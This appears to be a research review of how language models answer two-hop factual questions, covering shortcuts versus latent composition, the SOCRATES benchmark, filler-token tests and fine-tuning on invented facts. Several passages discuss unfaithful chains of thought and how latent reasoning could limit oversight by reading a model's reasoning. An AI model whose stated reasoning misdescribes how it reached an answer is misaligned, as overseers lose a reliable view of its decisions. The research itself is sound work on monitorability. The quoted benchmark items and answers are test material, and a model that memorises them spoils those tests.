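# Shortcuts and composition in two-hop question answering by language models

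## Two-hop questions and the two ways a model can answer them

A two-hop question asks for a fact about something that it describes but does not name. For example, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" asks about Texas without naming it. A person would normally work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, may do something similar internally. It may also have learned an association that leads directly from Dallas to Austin, from text that mentions both cities. Both routes give the same answer, so the answer alone does not reveal how the model reached it.

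The Dallas example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. When they gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continued with "Austin". They asked whether the model had inferred Texas on the way or had used a "shortcut", such as a memorised completion of a similar sentence.

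Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write such questions as nested functions. A relation r takes one entity and returns another. Here r1 is "the state containing" and r2 is "the capital of", so r1(Dallas) = Texas and r2(Texas) = Austin. The whole question is

r2(r1(e1)) = e3

where e1 is the head entity (Dallas), e3 is the answer entity (Austin), and e2, the value of r1(e1), is the bridge entity (Texas). Each application of a relation is a hop. The notation only makes sense if a relation has one value, or one that is much better known than the rest, and Yang and colleagues restrict themselves to such facts. "The capital of" qualifies. "A city in" would not.

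Both facts have to come from what the model stored in training. If the prompt states that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and that his mother is Lula, the model can name the singer's mother by combining those two statements, which is a different and generally easier task.

### What happens before the first word of an answer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token occupies a position in the sequence. The text then goes through processing stages called layers, always in the same order. Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta, has 32 layers.

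At every token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. According to a newsletter essay, *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, it is called "residual" because each layer adds to what is there without overwriting it, and "stream" because it carries information forward through the network. Attention components and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) make these additions. Attention components move information between positions, so what the model has computed at "Dallas" can reach the end of the sentence. MLPs work within a single position, and earlier research suggests that they hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

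A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces one token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again to produce the next, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) describe in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it out as a token, which then enters the first layer in the next pass.

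To give a latent answer, one with no written intermediate step, the model must complete both hops in the right order by the end of the pass that produces the first token, here "Austin". Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) explain in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* why this is difficult. Suppose a model stores the first fact around layer 20 and the second around layer 10. By the time it finds the bridge entity, it has passed the layer where it could have looked up the second fact. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in a usable order, so layer order alone should limit accuracy to roughly 50%. Balesni and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound, because a model may store the same fact in more than one place.

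Extra tokens before the answer can improve accuracy even when they have no content. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, and the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on two-hop questions rose from 46% to 60%. The extra tokens let the model compute more in parallel but don't give it more layers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, note that the longest sequence of steps a standard transformer can compute without writing any out is proportional to its number of layers, and that designs which feed internal states back into the model could lengthen this sequence greatly. The argument about layer order therefore applies to standard transformers but might not apply to those designs.

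### The two routes

On the compositional route, the model retrieves the bridge entity and uses it to find the answer. While processing "the state containing Dallas", it forms an internal representation of Texas, and later layers combine that representation with "capital" to produce Austin.

The shortcut route is any internal path to the answer that does not use the bridge entity. There are two main kinds of shortcut, and how to exclude one depends on its kind. A subject-object association links the head entity directly to the answer entity. For example, Dallas and Austin often appear together, so one makes the other likely. A relation-object guess does not use the head entity. Suppose a model must complete a sentence saying that the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born took place in "the country of". The right answer is the United States (1984, Los Angeles), but "the country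 of" already makes that answer likely for a model trained on a lot of English text, whichever actress is named. The Dallas question is harder to guess this way, since "the capital of the state containing" has fifty possible answers.

A shortcut may also be more general than a memorised sentence. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) raises the possibility that models encode the composed relation, so that "capital of the state containing" is a single learned step from city to capital. Such a step could work for many cities and would still skip identifying the state.

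A model can use both routes at once. Yang and colleagues expect a model's prediction to draw on several pathways, from simple matching of words that occur together to real multi-hop reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model used both routes in the Dallas example.

### Rival definitions of a shortcut

Researchers mostly agree on what a shortcut is, but they use different tests to identify one, and these tests can give different results for the same answer.

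One test is to delete the head entity from the question. If the model still produces the answer, it did not need two hops. To limit this shortcut, Greenblatt chose templates with so many possible answers that always picking the most common one would succeed less than 5% of the time. He also avoided descriptions that are practically names. Andrew Johnson is so often introduced as "the 17th US president" that a question about the 17th president's birthday is closer to one hop than two.

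Another test is whether the head entity and the answer entity occur together in the training text. If they do, the model could have learned the direct link, so the question is suspect whether or not the model used that link. This criterion was used to build SOCRATES, a set of test questions screened for such pairs. It is hard to apply properly because training collections are enormous and often secret. Balesni and colleagues cite the difficulty of filtering these collections as a reason to be careful about how much of a model's success memorisation explains.

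Another test uses only the model's answers. If a model answers the two-hop question correctly but fails when asked which state Dallas is in, it presumably did not use Texas as an intermediate step. This test is easy to run, but a model can fail a single-hop question because of its wording even when the fact is available to it.

The last test uses the model's internal activations. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, call processing "direct" or "idiomatic" when they can find no readable sign of the bridge entity in the residual stream as the model computes the answer.

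One of their own tasks shows that these tests can give very different results. They gave a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 ten examples pairing a film with its director's birth year, then a new film title for which the model had to supply the year. For *Cape Fear*, the director is Martin Scorsese and the answer is 1942. In almost every case that the model got right, they could find no trace of the director.

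- By the internal test, then, these answers are shortcuts.
- By the single-hop test they are not, because Khandelwal and Pavlick analysed only examples where the model also knew who directed the film and when that director was born.
- The partial-question test would probably clear them too. Directors' birth years vary, and guessing a common one would seldom be right.
- The training-text test could go either way from film to film. Any short biography of Scorsese is likely to contain both "Cape Fear" and "1942".

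The tests disagree partly because they measure different things. Partial questions and training text show whether a shortcut was available, while single-hop answers and internal states give indirect evidence about whether the model took one. Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge that their methods can decode some but not all of the relevant structure, so the model might still have represented a director that they did not detect. Conversely, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models retrieved the right bridge entity but their higher layers often did not use it. If a shortcut is a path that does not use the bridge entity, finding Texas inside the model does not rule one out.

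### The compositionality gap

The usual historical starting point is *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Ofir Press and colleagues. They asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and found that the models often answered each part correctly but got the combined question wrong. The compositionality gap is the proportion of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, out of those for which it answers both single hops correctly. If a model answers both single hops correctly for 100 questions and gets 60 of the two-hop versions right, its gap is 40%.

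Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap again on newer models. Over four tasks it fell from 72% to 39% as Llama 3 grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, with no improvement between the 70-billion and 405-billion versions. Models that write out reasoning before they answer did better. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation without that training. (Only two of the four tasks concerned facts about entities. The others involved translating antonyms into Spanish and doing arithmetic.)

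Greenblatt's results suggest that latent two-hop answering has improved since. On his questions, GPT-4 got 9.7% right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. These are accuracies over all questions, so they are not directly comparable with the gap. Greenblatt notes that Gemini's reasoning mode cannot be switched off. He counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but says there is a small chance that some reasoning went unseen.

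The gap counts failures, but it does not distinguish correct answers produced by composition from those produced by a shortcut. A model that had memorised the answer to every two-hop question would have a gap of zero without ever composing anything. Studying composition through correct answers therefore requires first removing those that a shortcut could have produced.

### Chains written before the answer and after it

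Models can also explain their answers with a stated chain, which is text that names the bridge entity and presents the answer as following from it, such as "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." The chain's faithfulness is how accurately it describes how the model reached its answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, lists faithfulness among the critical questions that remain open. Faithfulness is separate from truth, since both facts in the Dallas chain are true but the chain could still misdescribe what the model did.

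People who oversee a model by reading its chain of thought need to know how it reached its answer. Balesni and colleagues argue that the reliability of this oversight depends on whether models have to write out their reasoning. If a model got "Austin" from an association with "Dallas", its chain of thought about Texas is a good argument for the answer but misdescribes how the model reached it.

Whether the chain comes before or after the answer makes a large difference. When the model writes "Dallas is in Texas" first, "Texas" becomes part of the input to the pass that produces "Austin". That pass has only the second hop left to do and can use every layer for it. The chain can therefore be part of the process it describes, but it doesn't have to be. The model may have reached "Austin" internally while reading the question, and might have given the same answer whatever the chain said.

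When the model answers "Austin" first and explains afterwards, the explanation cannot have contributed to the answer, which was already fixed. The explanation may still draw on the computation that produced the answer, since attention lets later positions read internal states from earlier ones, and some trace of Texas may be among them. But a model that has learned both facts can write the same explanation without using any such trace, and would write it just as fluently if it had taken the shortcut.

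## Building questions that a shortcut cannot answer

One way to test whether a model can compose two facts is to ask it questions that no shortcut would answer. If it answers correctly without writing anything first, composition is the most likely explanation. The questions have to block both kinds of shortcut: associating the head entity with the answer entity, and guessing from the wording alone. The score must also exclude questions whose individual facts the model never learned, since failing those doesn't show whether it can compose facts.

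Yang, Kassner and colleagues made an elaborate attempt to build questions that a shortcut cannot answer, a set of 7,232 two-hop questions called SOCRATES. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* describes the set. It was released in 2024 and appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2025.

### How SOCRATES screens out shortcuts

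Yang and colleagues first looked for pairs of relations where each fact is well known but people have little reason to mention the head and answer entities together. "The state containing" followed by "the capital of" is a bad pair because any page about Texas might mention both Dallas and Austin. Birth years work better because they connect a person to everything else that happened that year, most of which has nothing to do with the person.

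A good pair of relations can still produce questions that a shortcut can answer. The question about Scarlett Johansson and the Summer Olympics leads from her birth year, 1984, to the United States, and many documents mention both her and the United States. For an obscure Danish cyclist born in 1988, the same wording leads to South Korea, and perhaps no document mentions both the cyclist and South Korea. The researchers therefore also had to check individual pairs of entities.

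The researchers could not search the secret training text of commercial models, so they searched a proxy corpus of 4.8 billion documents and removed questions whose head and answer entities occurred together in any document. This check can remove questions unnecessarily, because two names can share a document for unrelated reasons. It can also keep questions it should remove, because a developer may have trained on text outside the proxy corpus, and a search for names can miss an unusual spelling or a translation. The researchers also removed questions that a model could answer from a partial match in the wording, such as one asking for the city of a university whose name includes the city's.

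The other two checks depend on the model, because one model may be able to guess an answer that another cannot. To catch guesses, the researchers blanked out parts of the question, such as the actress's name in the Olympics example. If a model still gave the right answer, they counted the question as guessable for that model. *REALHOP* (2026) uses a similar test on questions that come with their evidence in the prompt. It deletes the evidence for one hop and checks whether the model's answer stays the same.

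The last check is for answers that contain written steps. Models sometimes ignore an instruction to answer immediately and write something like "1984, so the United States". Once the model has written "1984", the second hop is no longer latent. Yang and colleagues exclude such answers from the score as unusable, while Greenblatt counts them as wrong. Excluding them could inflate the score of a model that writes steps mainly on questions it would otherwise fail, but counting them as wrong penalises a model for ignoring the instruction even where it could have answered latently.

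### Latent composability

The score that results is latent composability. For a given model, let K be the set of questions that meet three conditions: the model answers both single-hop questions correctly, it cannot guess the answer from a partial question, and its response contains no written steps. Then

latent composability = (number of questions in K that the model answers correctly) ÷ (number of questions in K)

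As a hypothetical example, suppose a model faces 1,000 two-hop questions and knows both facts for 700 of them. It can guess the answers to 50 of those 700 from a partial question, and on another 50 it writes out a step. Removing these 100 leaves 600 questions in K. If the model answers 90 of the 600 correctly, its latent composability is 90 ÷ 600, or 15%.

Now suppose the model also got all 50 guessable questions right, and 45 of the 50 on which it wrote a step. Without the two exclusions, its score would be 185 out of 700, or about 26%. The compositionality gap, which doesn't use these exclusions, would be 74%, while latent composability of 15% corresponds to a gap of 85%. So in this invented case, close to half of the apparent success came from questions that are poor evidence of latent composition.

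The exclusions can also remove real successes. A model that could have guessed "United States" may still have worked out 1984 and used it. Latent composability is a success rate on the questions where a correct answer is reasonably good evidence of composition, so it can miss some of the composing that a model does.

### What the 2024 models could do

On SOCRATES as a whole, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a latent composability of 8.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 7.6%. When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, it reached 92.8%. It could evidently interpret the questions and use the facts, as long as it could write down the bridge entity before answering.

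Results differed greatly between types of question, which these overall figures don't show. The best models exceeded 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but reached only about 6% when it was a year.

The overall score is close to the score for years because 6,975 of the 7,232 items in SOCRATES (96%) are year questions. Only 166 items, about 2%, have a country as the bridge, and the other 91 have other kinds of bridges. If a model scored 6% on the year questions and 80% on the country questions, and knew a similar share of the facts in each group, those results alone would give an overall score of 7.6%. Failing every country question would lower that score by less than two percentage points. If the two types counted equally, their average would be 43%.

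The overall figure therefore mostly measures whether these models could recall a year internally and use it, which makes it a poor summary of how well they could compose facts in general. The country figure is based on at most 166 questions, so sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way, and questions that share a country or a pair of relations aren't fully independent. Still, error of this kind could not plausibly explain a gap between 6% and 80%.

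GPT-4o recalled the years correctly when it could write out its steps. Nearly all the questions go through a year, so it could not have scored 92.8% overall without doing about as well on those. Using a readout called Patchscopes, Yang and colleagues also found that models form an internal representation of the bridge entity more often on the types of question where latent composability is higher. This suggests that much of the trouble with years lies in the first hop, and that the model often fails to retrieve the year in time to use it. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that a person's country probably comes up in many contexts, while the birth year may appear only once, at the top of a biography, which could make the country easier to retrieve early.

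Yang and colleagues also tested released checkpoints of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to see when the ability develops. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Latent two-hop reasoning emerged during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so a model can acquire some of this ability without later training that teaches it to reason. OLMo's developers also publish its training data, so researchers can in principle check for shared documents directly instead of relying on a proxy.

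### How much difference the filter makes

On shortcut-prone questions, whose head and answer entities occur together, the same measurement overestimates latent composability roughly threefold.

Shortcuts may not account for all of that difference. Entities that share documents tend to be famous, and a model probably retrieves facts about famous entities faster and more reliably. It might therefore have more shortcuts available on those questions and also compose better. The comparison can't separate the two effects, but it shows that an unfiltered score is a bad estimate of the filtered one.

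Press and colleagues measured the compositionality gap with a dataset called Compositional Celebrities, which combines facts about celebrities in ways that people seldom would. One question, for example, asks for the telephone calling code of the country where Frida Kahlo was born. But when Yang and colleagues checked the dataset against their corpus, the head and answer entities appeared together in the corpus for 85.3% of the items.

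A strange question can still have an answer that often appears near its head entity. For example, the contact page of the Frida Kahlo museum in Mexico City would naturally include both her name and +52, Mexico's calling code. Models may still have combined the two facts to answer many of these questions, but the older models' true gap for latent composition could have been larger than the published one.

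### Arbitrary chains of facts

Greenblatt combined facts so arbitrarily that a direct association would be unlikely, rather than searching a corpus for pairs to remove.

Most of his chains start with a question whose answer is a whole number. This may be an element's atomic number, the age at which somebody died, a US state's number of seats in the House of Representatives, or a piece of trivia. The next question asks for the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the Union in that position, or the winner of a Nobel Prize, an Oscar or the Miss America competition in the year 1900 plus the number. Another hop can lead from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from an Oscar or Nobel winner to a birthday or birth year.

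One two-hop question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year (1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium). Rubidium is element 37, so the year is 1937 and the answer is the French novelist Roger Martin du Gard. There is no obvious reason for any text to link him with rubidium. A three-hop question, which Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly, asks for the birth year of the actor who won the Best Actor Oscar for a film released in the year (1900 plus Michael Faraday's age at death). Faraday died at 75, and Jack Nicholson, who won for a 1975 film, was born in 1937.

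Greenblatt applied his 5% limit on guessing to the intermediate values as well as the final answers. He also excluded chains that use the same kind of step twice, such as asking for the element whose atomic number is the atomic number of oxygen. To check that the individual facts were not the obstacle, he tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on each hop separately, and it got 99.7% right. It also got 96.8% of the full questions right when he let it reason in writing. Claude 3.5 Haiku should be reasonably good at guessing but did very badly on the two-hop questions, which suggests that guessing doesn't help much on these templates.

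This design has gaps that the SOCRATES corpus check would catch. One of Greenblatt's questions asks for the motto of the 35th state to join the Union, which is West Virginia. An encyclopaedia article on West Virginia probably gives both its order of admission and its motto. A model could have learned a link from "35th state" to the motto, so this question is more like the Dallas example than the rubidium one.

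The number of hops and the use of filler tokens, contentless tokens after the question, both made a large difference to accuracy on the full set:

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 got 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three, which is within the range guessing could reach. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. Claude Opus 4 did better than the newer Claude Opus 4.5. Greenblatt commented that Opus 4.5 costs a third as much and might simply be smaller.

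Gemini's 60% is not directly comparable to the 6% that the best models of 2024 scored on year questions in SOCRATES. Many of Greenblatt's chains also go through a year or another number, but his figures count every question, including any for which the model lacks one of the facts. His models were also given worked examples and filler tokens first. Comparing Gemini with GPT-4, which scored low on Greenblatt's own set, gives better evidence of progress because both were tested on the same kind of question, although GPT-4 may have scored lower because it had learned fewer of the facts.

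As with SOCRATES, results depend heavily on which facts the questions use. On a smaller set restricted to facts that Greenblatt considered more salient, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%. His tentative explanation is that Gemini is unusually good at recalling prizewinners, and the smaller set had none.

### Sequence is harder than quantity

Some of Greenblatt's other tests help show what makes these questions difficult. One uses a challenge from a prediction market that Leo Gao set up in 2023 on whether language models would be able to compose facts without written reasoning by 2026. Gao's easier question asked for the sum of the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got this right in all 128 attempts.

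This question requires two facts and an addition, but neither fact depends on the other. A model can retrieve both in the same layers and then add them. Gao's harder question asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model needs the sum before it can look up the element. Gemini answered correctly 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without them. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never got it right.

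The same contrast appeared when Greenblatt wrote many questions of each type. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of the sums right but only 7.3% of the questions that also required using the sum to find an element. Gemini got 89.0% and 36.0%. These models can retrieve several facts and combine them in one go, but they are much worse when one retrieval depends on the result of another, as we would expect from the argument about layer order.

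In another test, Greenblatt removed the need for stored facts by giving Opus 4.5 tables containing every fact it would need, so each hop only required finding a matching string in the prompt. When he repeated the problem and the tables in the prompt, the model solved every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. It can evidently follow a chain of facts when they are in the prompt, but has difficulty retrieving them from memory in the right order.

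### Doubts about Gemini and about filler tokens

Because Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mode can't be switched off, Greenblatt tried to discourage reasoning by beginning the model's reply for it and showing it 20 worked examples. He sent the questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. If OpenRouter sometimes failed to return the reasoning text, some replies that looked latent would actually have used written reasoning.

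Greenblatt puts the chance that this seriously inflated the results at a bit less than 10%. He limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little space for hidden reasoning, and a much higher limit barely changed the results. Gemini also did badly on four-hop questions, where hidden written steps should have helped a lot. The results could also be too low, since an odd prompt and a reply that begins with words the model didn't write may hurt its performance.

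It is unclear whether filler tokens help in general. In Greenblatt's tests, they nearly doubled accuracy for Opus 4 on two-hop questions and for Gemini on three-hop questions, and repeating the question worked about as well. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models without chain of thought on a wide range of tasks and found practically no effect from filler tokens at any length. It also found that repeating the question modestly helped OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Opus models, including consistent gains on a task called n-hop lookup.

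*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up, applies the same tests to a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Adding 500 filler tokens raised the model's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, but shorter runs of filler lowered its score on a task involving numerical answers about scheming. The effect seems to vary with both model and task, so we can't assume that filler tokens help, and scores on two-hop questions are hard to compare unless they were measured with the same amount of filler.

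### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

The same follow-up found that Astra answered every question in the n-hop lookup task correctly, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5, and kept perfect accuracy up to ten hops. The follow-up does not specify whether the facts came from the model's memory or from the prompt. These scores look more like the results of Greenblatt's test with tables than those of his test with stored facts, so they may be weak evidence of latent recall.

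Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, tested stored facts more directly in September 2026. He wrote 24 prompts, mostly multi-hop questions, and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. He instructed the models to answer in the first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 samples per model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

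Four of the prompts form a useful series, because they share an ending and differ in how far back the chain begins. All four ask for an element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor has given his name to the international airport of a capital city. The easiest names the city, and the others describe it less and less directly:

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
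|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, as expected if the model works through the steps and may fail at any of them. The drop from 62% to 20% seems to come from the extra step itself, because the added fact, Einstein's birthplace, is famous and Astra very probably knows it. The difference between 70% and 62% could be chance, with 50 samples each.

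Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is around four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and that Sol's is two or three. He acknowledges that the test was informal, gives no error bars, and thinks his hop count may be off by one. Twenty attempts at one question measure how reliably a model answers that question, not what share of questions it can answer.

His prompts did not go through a filter like SOCRATES's either. He invented the questions himself, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them whole, and he keeps the answers out of the post so that future models won't train on them. But a model might skip some of the hops by guessing. Few capitals have an airport named after an inventor, so the end of the question narrows down the city before the model has worked out anything about Ulm or the Danube. The SOCRATES blanking test might well have marked these prompts as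 guessable. Sol's failure on the longer versions suggests that the guess is not obvious, at least for Sol. Subramani says that Astra may answer some questions without going through every step.

He suggests the improvement occurred because Astra may be a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Looping would ease the problem of layer order, because a model that finds the bridge entity too late on one run could still use it on the next. However, Raschka treats accounts of Astra's architecture as rumours in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, so the link between looping and these results remains a hypothesis.

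### What filtering cannot settle

A filter can only remove the shortcuts its designers thought to look for. A corpus search detects documents that contain both entities, but it would not detect a composed relation that the model learned as one step and can apply to new pairs. Blanking out the head entity would not detect it either, because the model needs the head entity for that step too. Balesni and colleagues warn that apparent successes may depend on shortcuts experimenters cannot see. One response is to train a model on invented facts, so that the experimenter knows what the model has read about them. However, models have composed such facts much less successfully than natural ones.

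Low scores can also mislead. The models of 2024 failed on most year questions but succeeded on most country questions, so a set of only year questions would have suggested that they could hardly compose. The surviving questions are also unusual by construction, since they tend to join things that people don't discuss together. A model may be slower to retrieve a fact about an obscure person than one about a celebrity.

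Even a perfect filter would not show how the model answers ordinary questions. People mostly ask about related things, and the filter removes those questions. "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" would fail the SOCRATES corpus check. If a model correctly answers 80% of the questions about countries that pass the filter, it can evidently find a country internally and use it. But when a familiar association would lead to the same answer, the model might still compose, take the shortcut, or do both.

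Lindsey and colleagues found both routes active in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Dallas question, so the claim in Pan and colleagues' survey that models skip constructing the bridge entity internally on shortcut-prone questions is too strong as a general rule. The threefold difference between shortcut-prone and filtered questions indicates that models give more correct answers when a shortcut is available, but they may still have composed many of those answers, including some they could have reached through the shortcut alone.

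## Training models on invented facts to control which route is available

Instead of filtering questions, researchers can invent the facts. Suppose a researcher makes up a man called Russ, his wife Hay, and her birthplace, the city of Showing. No existing text connects Russ to Showing. If a model learns the two facts separately and can then give the birthplace of Russ's spouse, it did not rely on a previously learned association between Russ and Showing.

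Balesni and colleagues ran this experiment with invented people. They fine-tuned four finished models, which means they trained them further on new text. The models were Llama 3 8B, Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini.

### Two facts learned separately

The training data covered 693 invented trios of a person, a spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For 450 trios, the data included both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with written steps, to teach the models to compose. For the other 243, the data included only the single facts, and the two-hop questions served as the test. Each question came in 30 wordings, for a total of 68,580 question-and-answer pairs, so that the models would learn the fact and not only a particular sentence.

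All four models learned the single facts and did well on the test questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, all four scored at chance.

Accuracy can miss partial learning, so Balesni and colleagues also measured how much probability the two open models gave to the right answer. A model that was starting to compose should give the right city at least slightly more probability than a random city. Neither model did so at any stage of training.

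Layer order can't explain a failure this complete, since about half of the pairs should have been in a usable order by luck. The researchers still tested this explanation by training the first-hop facts into the lower layers of Llama and the second-hop facts into higher ones, but accuracy stayed at chance. They also rewarded the model for forming a representation of the spouse at layer 10 while it read the question. It learned to do this for the people in its two-hop training examples but not for those in the test, so it had apparently memorised the training examples without learning to look up a spouse.

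### Facts in one document, and facts the model already knew

Llama answered some of the two-hop questions correctly when both facts were in the same training document, with Russ's marriage in one sentence and Hay's birthplace in the next. Adding sentences about the couple's heights and hobbies between the two facts made little difference. Adding facts about three other trios lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten brought it back to chance.

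This is weaker evidence of composition than it may seem. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when the facts share a document, the model can learn to predict Showing directly from Russ. That link would be a shortcut, so the experiment may have created the kind of association that invented facts were supposed to rule out. The result does support the decision to screen SOCRATES for entities that share a document.

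Llama also answered some questions when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with facts about ten other trios. Attention can then read both facts directly, so the model doesn't have to retrieve either from memory.

The most informative test combined an invented fact with a natural one. The researchers trained Llama on 17 small sets of facts that connect invented people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language. The answer is Martin Odersky, and Llama could have learned that he created Scala only from its original training.

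Llama got more than 99% of the invented facts right, about 65% of the natural ones, and about 20% of the two-hop questions. If it could only answer a two-hop question when it knew the natural fact, it succeeded on around 30% of those it could have answered, though this is a rough figure because the percentages are averages over many kinds of question. No text had linked Hassan-Virtanen to Odersky, so the model couldn't have recalled that link directly. It also gave the right answers clearly more probability than the same answers shuffled between questions, so guessing from the wording doesn't explain the result. Some questions may still offer a clue, such as those about countries of birth, where the common Finnish surname Virtanen might suggest Finland by itself.

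Balesni and colleagues conclude that language models can definitely compose facts latently. It is hard to think of another explanation, at least for the question about Scala.

The researchers hypothesize that the failures occur because a bridge entity has two roles. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. Nothing in the training forces the internal representations for these roles to match. When the model writes "Hay", the word becomes an input and the problem disappears. The researchers acknowledge that this hypothesis doesn't explain why one natural fact is enough to make composition possible. Differences in learning rate, number of training passes and paraphrasing didn't explain it either.

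*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* warns that testing only on real-world facts can produce spurious successes, while testing only on invented facts can produce spurious failures. A researcher misled by the failures might conclude that models have to write out their reasoning, so that people can safely oversee them by reading it. The paper's title was changed accordingly from *The Two-Hop Curse*, which it was called in 2024.

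### Composition that appears after long training

Fine-tuning adds invented facts to a model already trained on a large amount of other text. Other researchers train small transformers from scratch on invented facts alone, which lets them control all of the training data.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 single facts about 2,000 invented entities. They left 5% of these facts out of all two-hop training examples. From the other 95%, they made about seven two-hop training examples per fact and kept further two-hop questions for testing.

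After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new two-hop questions had never exceeded 9.2%. With continued training, accuracy on new questions approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. This delayed change from memorising to generalising is known as grokking. It happened only for questions whose facts had appeared in other two-hop training examples. On questions about the 5% of facts excluded from those examples, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

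Wang and colleagues explain both results by where the model stores its facts. The lower layers hold one copy, which the model uses to find the bridge entity, and the upper layers must hold another for the second hop. Storing every fact twice still takes less storage than memorising about seven two-hop answers per fact, and training mildly favours solutions that take less, so the model eventually switches to using two copies. It switches sooner when there are more two-hop examples per fact. With 18 per fact, accuracy on new questions reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting its training data, whereas adding entities at the same ratio did not speed up the switch. But the upper layers store only facts that were used for a second hop in training, and the 5% set apart were never used that way.

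The researchers also trained models to compare two entities, for instance by age. The models succeeded even with facts that had never appeared in a comparison, because a model can look up both ages in the same layers and so needs only one copy of each fact. Greenblatt's models probably did better on sums than on sequences for the same reason.

### Counting the copies

If latent composition requires two copies of each fact, it should take up more of a model's capacity. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) of the research group EleutherAI tested this prediction in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*. They relied on an earlier finding that a fully trained transformer can store about two bits of factual information per parameter (a number that training adjusts). A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so it takes about ten bits to pick out one person from a thousand.

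Consider a world of 1,000 people, each with 17 relations such as "boss" or "mother" to other people. A model could answer two-hop questions about them in three ways, with very different storage costs (leaving out the cost of learning the names):

| Method | Answers to store | Bits | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the facts, used for both hops | 17,000 | 170,000 | 85,000 |
| Two copies, one for each hop | 34,000 | 340,000 | 170,000 |
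| Every two-hop answer memorised separately | 289,000 | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |

Johnston and colleagues trained models with between 250,000 and 15 million parameters on worlds of 1,000 to 250,000 people. They estimated how much each model had learned by subtracting its remaining uncertainty about the answers from the total information in the data. For models that answered directly, the results fitted two copies of the facts far better than either alternative. Models that wrote out the bridge entity could exceed the two-copy limit and came close to the one-copy limit. This makes sense because a model that has written down the bridge entity can use the same copy of the facts for the second hop.

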